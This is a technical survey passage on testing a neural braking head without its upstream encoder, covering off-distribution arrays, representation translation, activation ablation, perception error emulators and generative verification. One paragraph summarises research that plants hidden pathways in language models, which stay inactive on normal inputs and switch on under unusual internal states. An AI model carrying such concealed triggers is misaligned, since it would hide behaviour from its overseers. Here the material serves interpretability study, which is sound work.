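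The braking head's most important rule is to brake for every array that represents a pedestrian less than 12 m away. No formula describes that set of arrays. Salay and Czarnecki discuss a milder form of this difficulty, the grounding problem, for images. A formal definition of a pedestrian as connected legs, arms, torso and head cannot be used to check an image until somebody defines a leg in terms of pixels. For the braking head, somebody would have to define a leg in terms of 1,048,576 numbers without labels.

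An engineer can avoid the problem by choosing a simpler set, such as all arrays whose numbers lie between the lowest and highest values the encoder has produced. A property that holds throughout that set holds for every real array inside it, and a monitor in the car can check that the arrays stay inside. If the engineer can prove the property for the whole set, the proof is better evidence than any number of tests, and step 3 fails. But the set contains a vast number of arrays that no image produces. If the proof fails because of one of those, the engineer has learned nothing about the car. A narrower set, such as all small changes to one real array, avoids most of these cases but requires a real array to start from, which only the encoder can supply.

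Even for AI that engineers can already assess under existing safety standards, the Bureau of Indian Standards document considers some formal verification possible, but hardly for a whole system. A draft ISO/IEC specification on formal methods, simulation and evaluation for AI likewise treats these methods as a complement to testing.

### When the upstream network is missing

The conclusion applies only where the real encoder is available. It may not exist yet, or it may belong to another company that will not release its weights. In ordinary software, a stub is most useful in this situation, because designers can agree on the interface first and two teams can then work separately until their parts are ready.

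A learned representation reverses that order, because training the encoder creates the interface. Before then, a team has nothing to imitate and nothing to train the head on, so whoever trained the head must have had an encoder, or at least arrays from one. A supplier that has never run its customer's encoder presumably trained the head on recorded arrays that the customer sent. It can set some of them aside for testing and needs no emulator. But if the customer later retrains the encoder, the supplier lacks the version that will be in the car.

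A company that wants to keep its encoder secret can also offer it as a service that takes the supplier's images and returns arrays. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues classify tests of such a service's programming interface as component integration testing. The fees and waiting times for each test strengthen the economic case for an emulator, but they don't make the emulator more realistic.

Separate tests are still useful when the encoder is available. The Bureau of Indian Standards document describes system-level testing as a complement to detailed verification, and if a combined test fails, testers can't tell from that result alone whether the encoder or the head was at fault. So "better" in step 5 has to mean better evidence of how the head will behave in the car.

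### The version that survives

The supplier can test some properties of the head before seeing the final encoder, so it is too strong to say that the head cannot be tested in isolation. These properties include its input size, output range, speed and memory use. The supplier can also compare the head's 32-bit and 8-bit versions, and may be able to prove some properties over ranges of numbers. For these purposes, testing in isolation often takes fewer resources than testing after integration, and any fault it finds is certainly in the head.

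The claim is right for the question the customer cares about most, whether the head brakes when it should. To answer it, the supplier needs arrays from the encoder that will be in the car, or from an imitation checked against it. Each array must also belong to a scene for which somebody knows the right decision. The complaint about cost may not hold in a particular project, for instance if scenes are slow to render and the team runs hundreds of thousands of tests, but the complaint about realism does not depend on the price of computing.

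Even then, the two networks need not run at the same time. The customer can run the encoder, save its arrays and send them to the supplier, who tests the head alone on real input. The argument therefore strongly supports using the real encoder's output, but gives less support for postponing the first serious test until integration.

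## Why an invented representation can mislead a test

A supplier that has no arrays from the encoder can still run the braking head, because the head accepts any array of the right size. Ordinary programs often reject meaningless inputs. A square-root function, for example, should raise an error for a negative number. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast this with an animal image classifier that, given a picture of a car, returns the name of an animal without warning. The braking head likewise returns a number between 0 and 1 for a made-up array, and that number may be unrelated to how the car will behave.

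### False alarms and missed faults

Suppose an encoder takes in a single number x and produces the pair (x, x²), so that 2 becomes (2, 4) and −1 becomes (−1, 1). Two suppliers each deliver a head that should output x². If z1 and z2 stand for the two numbers in the pair, the heads are

h1(z1, z2) = z1² and h2(z1, z2) = z2.

Both heads output x² for every pair the encoder can produce, so testing them with the encoder would never find a difference. A tester without the encoder might try (2, 0). Then h1 outputs 4 and h2 outputs 0, and the tester concludes that at least one head is faulty. But the encoder never produces (2, 0), because the second number is 0 only when x is 0, so the supplier doesn't need to retrain h2 because of this result.

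An off-distribution representation is an input that the real encoder never or almost never produces, such as (2, 0). Checking each number separately would not catch it, because the encoder can produce a 2 in first place, as in (2, 4), and a 0 in second place, as in (0, 0), but never both together.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for almost any encoder, mixing real arrays in this way eventually creates an array that the encoder cannot produce. For example, if the real pairs fill a disc of radius r around the origin, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first number of the first pair with the second number of the second gives (r, r), which is r√2, or about 1.41r, from the origin and so outside the disc. The only exceptions are encoders whose real arrays fill a rectangle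 with sides parallel to the axes, or its equivalent in more dimensions.

Invented arrays can also hide a fault. Suppose a tester writes (1, 0) for a pedestrian and (0, 1) for a pole, and the head brakes whenever the first number is larger. The head passes both tests. But at dusk, the real encoder produces (0.5, 0.5) both for a pole and for a pedestrian in dark clothes. The numbers are equal, so the car does not brake for either. No head could get both cases right, but one that braked at (0.5, 0.5) would stop for the pedestrian. A tester who doesn't know that the encoder produces this array has no reason to try it.

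### How far two failure rates can differ

A general inequality covers both errors. Let f(z) be any failure measure between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the head fails on array z and 0 if it does not. Let P be the distribution of arrays in the car and Q their distribution in the test. Then

|average of f under P − average of f under Q| ≤ TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of arrays. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the following example, the arrays in each row look the same in the car and in the test, and only the shares differ:

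| Kind of array | Share in the car | Share in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in full view | 90% | 80% |
| Pedestrian half hidden | 10% | 5% |
| Array the encoder never produces | 0% | 15% |

The distance is 0.15, because the test gives 15 percentage points too much weight to the last row and 15 too little to the other two together. If the head fails on every array in the last row and on no others, the measured failure rate is 15 per cent when the true rate is zero. If it fails on all the half-hidden pedestrians and nothing else, the measured rate is 5 per cent when the true rate is 10. The gap between the measured and true rates cannot exceed 15 points, because it is widest when the head fails on every array that one distribution contains more often than the other, and on no others.

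The example of the pedestrian and the pole requires a small change to the definitions, because braking is sometimes the correct decision for the array (0.5, 0.5) and sometimes not. The inequality still holds if z is an array paired with the correct decision, and P and Q are the distributions of these pairs.

For the braking head, the inequality gives no useful bound. The image has 786,432 numbers and the array has 1,048,576, and ordinary layers cannot make a set of images fill a space with more dimensions than the images have. The encoder's outputs therefore have zero volume in the space of arrays, just as the pairs (x, x²) form a curve with zero area in the plane. Any stand-in that spreads its arrays over the whole space, such as a generator of random numbers, has probability 0 of producing an array that the encoder could output, while the real encoder has probability 1. The distance is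 therefore 1, so the inequality shows only that the two failure rates differ by at most 1, which is true of any two failure rates.

Computers round numbers, so the space of possible arrays is not strictly continuous, but counting the arrays gives much the same answer. With 256 levels per pixel value, there are 2^6,291,456 possible images, so the encoder can produce at most that many arrays. An array of 32-bit numbers can take about 2^33,500,000 values, so the encoder can produce fewer than one in 2^27,000,000 of them.

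A test can still be accurate when the bound is useless. Suppose a stand-in for the toy encoder adds a tiny random error to each number and produces (2.001, 4.001) instead of (2, 4). Its pairs almost never fall exactly on the curve, so the distance is still 1. But h1 outputs about 4.004 and h2 outputs 4.001, so a test of either head would give nearly the right result.

Large departures can also be harmless, if they don't affect the head's output. Grant and colleagues give the example of a change v to the array h that disappears when the array is multiplied by the next weights W, because Wv = 0 and so W(h + v) = Wh. Suppose the braking head uses the 256 numbers in each cell only through 64 weighted sums. At least 256 − 64 = 192 independent directions of change in each cell then have no effect on the output, and a tester can calculate them from the head's weights without the encoder. The output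 depends on only 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 sums, which is fewer than the numbers in the image, so the volume argument no longer applies. The distance may still be close to 1, but the tester would need real arrays to find out.

### Why meanings do not carry over between encoders

A team that had learned to write valid arrays for one encoder might hope to reuse them with the next. Reordering the numbers in each cell is enough to spoil this, and a rotation spoils it more thoroughly because it mixes the numbers together. Let R be a rotation matrix and Rᵀ its transpose, which rotates back, so that RᵀR leaves every array unchanged. Replace the encoder E by E′(x) = R E(x) and the head H by H′(z) = H(Rᵀz). Then

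H′(E′(x)) = H(RᵀR E(x)) = H(E(x)).

The car brakes exactly as before on every image, although in general every number in the array has changed. In the toy example, a quarter-turn changes (2, 4) into (−4, 2). The new version of h2 turns the pair back and outputs 4, which is correct. If a tester gives it the old pair (2, 4), it turns that into (4, −2) and outputs −2. The new h2 works correctly but fails the test because the input is in the old coordinates.

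If the encoder ends with a multiplication by weights and the head begins with one, an engineer can absorb the rotation R into those weights instead of adding a layer. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) treats rotations, changes of scale and shifts of the origin as changes that preserve the information in a representation.

Training produces such differences in practice. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small network several times on images of handwritten digits. The network compressed each image to two numbers and reconstructed the image from them. The plots of these number pairs differed from run to run, but the distances between points stayed approximately the same, as if someone had turned or flipped the plot. If retraining changes only the coordinates, a tester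 may be able to translate old arrays into new ones.

### Translating from one encoder to another

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, tested how far networks agree once a simple layer translates between them. They connected the early layers of one trained image classifier to the late layers of another through a single linear layer, and trained only that layer. Accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points when the networks had started from different random weights, and by at most about 5 points when one had learned its features from labelled images and the other from unlabelled ones. An untrained network stitched to a trained one did far worse, so the linear layer was not simply learning the task by itself.

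Moschella and colleagues removed the trained layer. They described each input by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors, because a rotation does not change angles. One of their tests used classifiers for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and scored them out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A classifier scored 80.91 with its own encoder and 0.07 when it received another encoder's arrays directly. When both the encoder and the classifier used angles to the anchors, the score with the other encoder was 44.72. On an easier task with 20 categories, the same change raised the score from 6.21 to 81.42.

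A more recent method translates without matching examples. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator called vec2vec between text encoders, which turn a passage of text into a single vector. Training it requires vectors from both encoders, but they can come from different texts. The training pushes translated vectors to be indistinguishable from the target encoder's real ones, to match the originals when translated back, and to preserve the similarities between texts.

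Jha and colleagues measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Before translation, encoders built on different base models gave the same text vectors that were nearly at right angles, with similarities between −0.03 and 0.04. After translation, the average similarities were between 0.74 and 0.87. In 82 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of encoders, the translated vector was closer to the correct text's vector than to any of the other 8,191 in its batch.

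These results count against the claim that an array's meaning is arbitrary from one encoder to the next. Much of that meaning survives retraining in a form that a fairly simple translator can recover. A supplier with labelled arrays from an old encoder could therefore translate them for a new one, but would still need real arrays from the new encoder to train the translator. For one pair of encoders, vec2vec worked almost as well with 50,000 vectors from one side as with a million, but with 10,000 it picked the right text only 1 per cent of the time. If the supplier had 50,000 arrays from the new encoder, it could also label the underlying scenes and test on those arrays directly.

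Even a good translation may be too inaccurate for the head. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.87 are √(2 − 2 × 0.87) ≈ 0.51 apart, about half the length of either vector. That error hardly matters for finding the right text among 8,192, but a head may depend on the part that the translation gets wrong. Average similarity is also a poor guide to quality. When Jha and colleagues translated between the encoders Granite and GTE, in that direction, vec2vec reached an average similarity of 0.87 and found the right text 95 per cent of the time. A simpler matching method reached 0.85 but almost never found the right text.

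The translators also did worse on unfamiliar material. Those trained on questions and Wikipedia text got between 1 and 100 per cent of matches right on medical records. Translations to or from CLIP, an encoder trained on both images and text, got between 0 and 72 per cent right even on the kind of text used to train the translators. All these encoders produce one vector per text, while the braking encoder produces a grid of 4,096 cells, so the results may be a poor guide to driving.

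Researchers also dispute how far networks agree. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the similarity scores for network width and depth and found little evidence of global convergence, though agreement on local neighbourhoods held up. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. If driving encoders behave the same way, an old array might still resemble the right scenes after translation but fall on the wrong side of the head's braking threshold.

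### Right answers from unreal arrays

The stitching results have a further weakness that matters for testing. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected layers from very different depths and still got high accuracy. They suspected that the connecting layer had found different arrays that happened to give similar results, rather than learning to imitate the arrays the receiving network normally receives.

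Balogh and Jelasity tested that suspicion in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024). They trained ten image classifiers of each of two types and connected their layers in two ways. In the first, they trained the connecting layer to make the final classification correct, as Bansal and colleagues had done. In the second, they trained it to reproduce the receiving network's usual arrays as closely as possible. They also trained a detector for each receiving layer to distinguish real arrays from off-distribution ones.

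When Balogh and Jelasity trained the connecting layer for correct classification, the stitched networks were mostly very accurate, but in most cases the detector could completely separate their arrays from real ones. This sometimes happened even when the connecting layer joined a layer to itself and began by copying the array unchanged. In those cases, training moved the arrays away from real ones because other arrays worked slightly better. When they trained for a close match instead, the networks with good accuracy also had realistic arrays.

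A head can therefore give the right answers on arrays that its encoder never produces. If a supplier adjusts its imitation until the head passes, the head may pass because of the adjustment itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) calls output matching potentially too forgiving for this reason, but adds that matching the arrays can be too strict because it penalises differences that don't affect the later layers' output.

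### Generated images that people can check

Researchers have measured how often invented inputs are useless when the inputs are images, because people can look at them. Riccio and Tonella studied five programs that generate images to make a classifier fail. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently assign it to one of the classifier's categories, and 220 people assessed the images, two per image. Two automatic checkers judged 84 per cent of the images valid overall and agreed with the human assessors 78 per cent of the time.

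A valid image can still have the wrong label. These programs slightly change an image with a known label and keep the original label. For photographs of house numbers, an average of only 38 per cent of the valid images still showed the original digit. One image that began as a 5 looked like a 1 to the assessors. A classifier that labels such an image "1" is right, but the test records a failure. The automatic checkers can also accept images that show no real object. They accepted all 20 "pizza" images that one program generated. The two human assessors agreed on ten of these, and rejected four of the ten because they showed no real object.

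Some newer programs change a latent vector, a compressed description from which a generative network produces an image. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared three kinds of generative network with the help of 364 assessors. Their program kept every number in the vector within the range seen in training, the kind of check that (2, 0) passes in the toy example.

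The results depended heavily on the task. For house numbers, a diffusion model using the larger of two sizes of change generated 95 images that the classifier got wrong. Both assessors recognised a house number in only 22 of them, and only 4 of those still showed the intended digit. For pizza, the same kind of model and size of change produced 73 images that the classifier got wrong. All were valid, and 63 still showed a pizza. Invented inputs can therefore be very good, but Maryam and colleagues needed people to identify the good ones. A tester who changes the braking array directly cannot use this check, because there is no picture for people to judge.

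### Replacing activations with zeros, averages or samples

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, often replace some of the numbers passed between layers and watch how the output changes, usually to learn which parts of the network matter for a task. Testing with a partly invented array is the same operation, so their experience applies here.

Three common replacements are zeros, the average over many inputs, and the value from another randomly chosen input. Suppose x in the toy example is equally often 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that the average of x² is 3.5. Replacing only the second number when x = 2 gives:

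| Replacement for z2 | Resulting pair | Output of h1 | Output of h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Zero | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Average | (2, 3.5) | 4 | 3.5 |
| Value from x = 3 | (2, 9) | 4 | 9 |

All three replacements fall off the encoder's curve, even the one whose value comes from a real input. They also affect h2 differently, although each removes the same information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect a network to treat zero as neutral.

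In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) measured how much the choice of replacement value matters. They distinguish "deletion", the loss of information the network needed, from "spoofing", the insertion of misleading information. A spoofed value may make the network treat one input as another, or combine with the remaining values in a way that never occurred in training. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant value that did the least damage. Any constant deletes all the information about the input, so any extra damage from another replacement must come from spoofing.

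They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences in which it has to supply the name of the person receiving something. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1 per cent as much damage as zeros, 33.0 per cent as much as the average and 17.7 per cent as much as values from random inputs. So most of the damage that these other replacements did to a typical component's test came from the replacement itself, not from the loss of the component. A tester who blanks out part of the braking array and sees the head fail could likewise mistake the effect of the blanking for the effect of losing that part. The choice of replacement also affects judgements about whole groups of components. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that one such group reproduced the network's behaviour less well when the rest of the network was replaced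 with values from other inputs than when it was replaced with averages.

A more careful tester might draw random vectors with the same averages and correlations as real ones. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested such vectors, estimating the statistics from 32,000 real ones. They started from a real vector in an early layer, moved it in small steps towards either another real vector or a random one, and recorded when the final layer changed most sharply. The sharpest change came after an average of 41 steps towards real vectors and 52 towards random ones. The difference between the two sets of step counts was 0.45 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

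Giglemiani and colleagues reduced this difference to 0.11 by building vectors from directions that a separate network had extracted from real ones, and by matching how often the directions occur and the angles between them. However, small changes to these invented vectors still affected the final layer more than small changes to real ones, which have little effect. A head tested on the invented vectors might therefore look more sensitive to small disturbances than it would be in the car. A tester has to check that invented vectors match real ones on the specific property being tested.

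Discarding invented arrays that lie far from the nearest real ones may not remove misleading results. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that distance was a poor guide to which results were misleading across 1,405,500 replacements. They added hidden pathways to four language models, designed to stay inactive on every normal input in their benchmark but to switch on when a replacement pushed the network into an unusual state. They then turned the pathways off to see which right answers depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the arrays that gave the right answer through a hidden pathway tended to lie closer to real arrays than those that gave it by the normal route.

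Liu and Chen planted these pathways, and ordinary networks may have few of them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful replacements relied on individual units working outside their normal range. In an unmodified version of Qwen2.5, a more recent model with 7 billion weights, the figure was about 30 per cent on a grammar task. The replacements in that experiment came from a search for ones that worked while avoiding the part of the array known to carry the real signal. The check can miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, as in (2, 0).

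## Recordings, mocks and emulators of the upstream network

A supplier can avoid most misleading arrays by getting its arrays from the encoder itself, or from a model trained to copy it. Both options depend on the customer's help, so early in a project the supplier may have nothing better than a mock.

### Mock data and mock models

Manke and colleagues built KUnit, a tool that creates mocks for programs that train a neural network. The programmer fills in two short interfaces, one for the data (the number of columns, the type of data and the task) and one for the network (its type and the task). KUnit uses the description of the data to generate a mock for testing the network, and vice versa.

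As in the truck-price example, KUnit tests the data preparation by training a simple mock model on the real data, and tests the model design by training the programmer's own network on synthetic data. The mock model has an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer, with settings from a table of standard choices. The synthetic data have no missing values or outliers, and contain 100 examples for each category or, when the task is to predict a number, ten for each column.

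The 50 programs in the evaluation contained 74 faults. KUnit found 63 of them, 10 of the 12 in data preparation and 53 of the 62 in model design. Most were mistakes that an expert could have spotted by reading the code. In 27 cases the output layer had the wrong activation function, in 9 the programmer had forgotten to scale the data, and in 8 the loss function did not suit the task. Of the model-design faults, 53 were in choices such as the activation or loss function, and KUnit caught 50 of these. In the other 9, training was slow or unstable, and KUnit caught only 3.

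Manke and colleagues compared KUnit with DeepDiagnosis, a tool that monitors the complete program while it trains on real data. KUnit found faults in all 25 programs that had faults in both halves. DeepDiagnosis found the data fault in 7 of them, in 5 it reported a numerical error without locating the source, and in 13 it found nothing. In three other programs, KUnit missed faults that depended on the range of the real data, and DeepDiagnosis found them in two. When 36 students and professionals tried both tools, they took an average of 12 minutes to debug a program with KUnit and 15 with DeepDiagnosis. Two of them dismissed 4 of KUnit's 42 reports about model design as false alarms.

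These results provide little evidence about learned behaviour, because a network that passes KUnit's tests has learned from synthetic data, and the weights in the finished product will come from a different training run. Manke and colleagues left out overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples, because testers need the original data to detect it. Testers could use a mock encoder, like random arrays, to check the range of the braking head's output, but not what the head has learned.

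### Replaying recorded arrays

For a test of what the head has learned, the customer can record real arrays. The customer drives with a camera, runs the encoder on every image and saves each array with its image and the encoder's version number. A person looks at the image, or reads the distance from a lidar measurement, and labels the frame "brake" or "do not brake". The supplier then runs the head on the saved arrays:

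```python
for frame in recording:
    assert frame.encoder_version == "7.2"
    score = braking_head(frame.array).item()
    assert (score > 0.5) == frame.should_brake
```

The label comes from the image, so nobody has to interpret the array's million numbers. The version check matters because an array from an older encoder has the same size, so the head would accept it without warning.

Recordings take up a lot of space. At 2 bytes per number, one array needs 1,048,576 × 2 = 2,097,152 bytes, or about 2.1 MB. An hour at 10 frames a second has 36,000 frames:

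| What the customer saves | Per frame | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed image, 1 byte per number | 0.8 MB | 28 GB |
| Encoder's array, 2 bytes per number | 2.1 MB | 75 GB |
| Only 64 weighted sums per cell, 2 bytes each | 0.5 MB | 19 GB |

Ordinary photo compression would widen the gap between the images and the arrays. The last row applies if the head uses each cell only through 64 weighted sums. Those sums depend on the weights in the head's first layer, so the saving lasts only while that layer stays the same.

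Retraining the encoder makes the arrays obsolete but leaves the photographs and labels valid. An encoder that takes 10 milliseconds per image can reprocess an hour of driving in 6 minutes. An encoder as slow as System 2 in Figure's first robot model would need about 86 minutes. A customer who owns the encoder can therefore store just the photographs and recompute the arrays when a test needs them. The supplier, who has no encoder, needs a new delivery of arrays after every encoder release.

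Developers also reuse saved features to speed up training. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes a planner whose features form a grid seen from above. Training used cached features from short snippets of driving instead of building them up frame by frame, which is slower.

Replay is a unit test by the usual definition, because only the head runs. But if the saved array for an image x is exactly E(x), the head outputs H(E(x)), the same result the joined networks would have produced. For the learned behaviour, replay is therefore an integration test in which the encoder and head run at different times. Faults are also as hard to locate as in any integration test, because the encoder may already have lost the information about the pedestrian. The supplier could train a second head on the same arrays to check whether that information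 is still there, though failure by both heads would not prove that it is missing.

Some integration faults never appear in replay. The encoder in the car may be the wrong version, or it may deliver its array late or in a different number format. The supplier can test for these faults only by connecting the real parts.

A recording also does not change with the head's decisions. Suppose the recorded car drove at a steady 10 m/s, but the head under test brakes at 5 m/s². After one second the car should be 2.5 m behind its recorded position, and after two seconds it should have stopped, 10 m behind. The recorded arrays still show the street from the positions the driver reached. Replay can therefore test the decision in each frame. The tester needs new arrays, for the positions the head's decisions lead to, to find out whether a series of decisions avoids a collision.

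### Adding realistic errors to an object list

An emulator can calculate an output for whatever situation the simulator has reached. The best-developed emulators imitate object detectors. A perception error model takes the true list of objects from a simulator and returns a list that a real perception system might have produced, with some objects missing and others slightly out of place. The planner then uses this list as if it came from the car's sensors.

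Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted such a model to the perception software in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They did so in four steps:

1. They ran Apollo on recorded sensor data from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, and saved the objects it detected.
2. They matched the detected objects to the true ones marked in the dataset, allowing a distance of at most 10 m between the two.
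3. They divided the area around the car into zones 30 degrees wide and 10 m deep, and sorted the objects in each zone by how much of them was visible.
4. For each zone and level of visibility, they estimated two numbers that describe how detection starts and stops, and five that describe the errors in distance and direction. Zones with few examples borrowed from their neighbours.

To produce a list, the model goes through the true objects one by one. It randomly marks each one as detected or missed, with a probability that depends on whether the car detected it a moment earlier. It then shifts the position of each detected object by a random error.

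The dependence of errors on the previous moment can matter more than the overall detection rate. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing any given ten frames in a row would be 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, but if a miss is followed by another miss 90 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9^9, or about 4 per cent. At 10 frames a second and 10 m/s, the car covers 10 m during such a gap. A tester who removed the pedestrian from the list independently in each frame would almost never see a gap this long. The review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes neural networks that learn this kind of dependence from recorded errors.

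Piazzoni and colleagues fitted separate models for a camera, for lidar and for all the sensors together, and ran each 500 times in three simulated scenarios. In the scenario where a pedestrian stepped into the road, the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian, or hit them, in 99.2 per cent of runs with the camera model and in none with the other two. The camera model placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that the planner did not foresee a collision. A test of the detection rate alone would have missed this, because the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did.

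It is harder to say whether a real car with that camera would do as badly. Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the car behaves as it would with the real perception system. Checking this properly for a model fitted to real recordings requires physical tests. They suggest comparing the distributions of errors as an easier but weaker check.

Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, could compare behaviour directly because their detector also worked on simulated lidar data. They trained a small network to imitate the detector from each object's position, speed, size and visibility. In one scenario, the vehicle ahead suddenly changes lane and reveals a parked car. They recorded how hard the automated car braked, with 1 as the maximum:

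| Source of the object list | Hardest braking | When |
|---|---|---|
| Real lidar detector | 1 | 13.5 s |
| Trained emulator | 1 | 13.5 s |
| True list with some objects removed by a simpler model | 0.518 | 15.8 s |
| True list with random errors in position and speed | 0.378 | 19.0 s |
| True list | 0.093 | 19.9 s |

The real detector missed the parked car at first, so the automated car had to brake hard. The random errors never removed an object from the list, so the planner never had to react to one that was detected late. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) reports that simplified assumptions about perception can substantially bias the results of traffic simulations too.

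Sadeghi and colleagues then tested a different detector on a much longer and more varied set of drives. The car had 60 collisions with other vehicles when it used the detector, 63 with the emulator and 23 with the true list. The emulator matched the detector less closely on other measures. The median time between collisions was 41 seconds with the detector and 63 with the emulator. The car also completed 94 per cent of its routes with the emulator, against 82 per cent with the detector, because the detector sometimes misclassified street furniture as an obstacle, while the emulator could not add objects that weren't there. The model that Piazzoni and colleagues built cannot add them either.

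In the parked-car test, the emulator cut the total time per frame from 1.64 to 0.09 seconds on a laptop processor. A graphics processor would run the detector much faster, so the emulator would save less time there. The team has to run the detector to collect training data, but only once per perception system, and can then test many planners with the emulator.

### Errors that several objects share

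Most of these models treat each object separately, although one cause can affect several. A detector that misses each of two pedestrians 10 per cent of the time will miss both 1 per cent of the time if the misses are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they always occur together because a parked van hides both pedestrians.

In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) built a model that processes the whole scene at once. It starts with one slot for each true object and 128 extra slots for objects that do not exist. Each slot can use attention to draw information from the other slots and the map. A random vector for each slot selects one of the learned error patterns. The model can therefore produce duplicates, false objects and errors shared by a whole row of parked cars.

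Hanselmann and colleagues emulated three camera-based detectors and gave the emulated detections to a learned planner. For DETR3D, one of the three, the planned path hit another object in 3.40 per cent of scenes with real detections and 3.56 per cent with emulated ones. The rates were equally close for the other two detectors. This similarity is better evidence for the emulator than a similar distribution of detection errors would be, although it does not show that the planner failed in the same scenes.

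Testers can also adjust the random vectors to find errors that make a collision more likely. Hanselmann and colleagues did this while keeping each number within three standard deviations of its average, and the collision rate rose by up to 85 per cent. The errors that caused these collisions were no larger than the detector's usual ones, and often smaller. A recording can't be searched this way because it contains only the errors that happened on the recorded drive.

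### From lists to arrays

*Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) explains that a planner can use emulated detections exactly as it uses real ones because both belong to the same vector space. Belonging to the same space is not enough for the braking head, since any 1,048,576 numbers belong to the same space as the encoder's arrays.

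Object lists have a further advantage because the simulator already holds the W in the formula W + ε, such as a pedestrian's true distance of 12.0 m. If the detector reports 12.4 m, the error is 0.4 m, and the emulator only has to learn how such errors vary. The encoder's array has no W, because no true array exists apart from the one the encoder produces. Without a measurable error to learn, the emulator has to predict the entire array, including details that an object list leaves out. Hanselmann and colleagues name emulating learned features as future work, because it would allow the same stress tests on driving networks whose modules train together.

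### Generated images for an aircraft controller

Verification researchers have instead generated a network's input images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 m/s. The network takes an image from a wing camera, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

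Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway. The proof required a definition of every image the camera might produce, but no formula describes what a runway looks like in 128 pixels. So they trained a generative network on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. This network produces an image from p, θ and two extra numbers, which represent variations such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Connecting it to the steering network gave a single network with four inputs, few enough for existing proof tools.

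They divided the possible values of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a program calculated the lowest and highest steering angles over all images the generator could produce there, then used these angles to find every cell the aircraft might reach next. Repeating the calculation showed that an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The calculation allows for the worst image at every step, so it does not depend on how errors follow one another in time.

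The proof covers only the images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues therefore searched for the generated image closest to each training image and measured the distance between the two. One version of the generator left out the dashes of the centre line almost entirely, so they rejected it. The version they kept produced odd images when the two extra numbers were near their limits of −1 and 1, so they restricted both to between −0.8 and 0.8. All the training images came from one 200 m stretch of a simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) refines the method and applies it to an emergency braking system, among other cases.

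Related work replaces the camera and the perception network together. For a similar taxiing problem, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) used 11,108 test images to count how often the network gave each estimate for each true position and heading. These counts become a table of probabilities, which a program uses to calculate how likely the aircraft is to reach an unsafe state. The errors in such a table depend only on the aircraft's current state. If low sun spoils the estimates for a whole minute, a table averaged over all lighting conditions scatters those errors across the run instead of keeping them together. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table for each environmental condition, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds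 a check of whether the resulting guarantees hold in the setting where the system will operate.

Neither an image generator nor a table of estimates produces the braking head's input. The encoder still has to turn the generator's images into arrays, so testing the head this way is an integration test with an artificial camera. The table replaces everything up to the final decision, including the head.

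### Predicting the encoder's array directly

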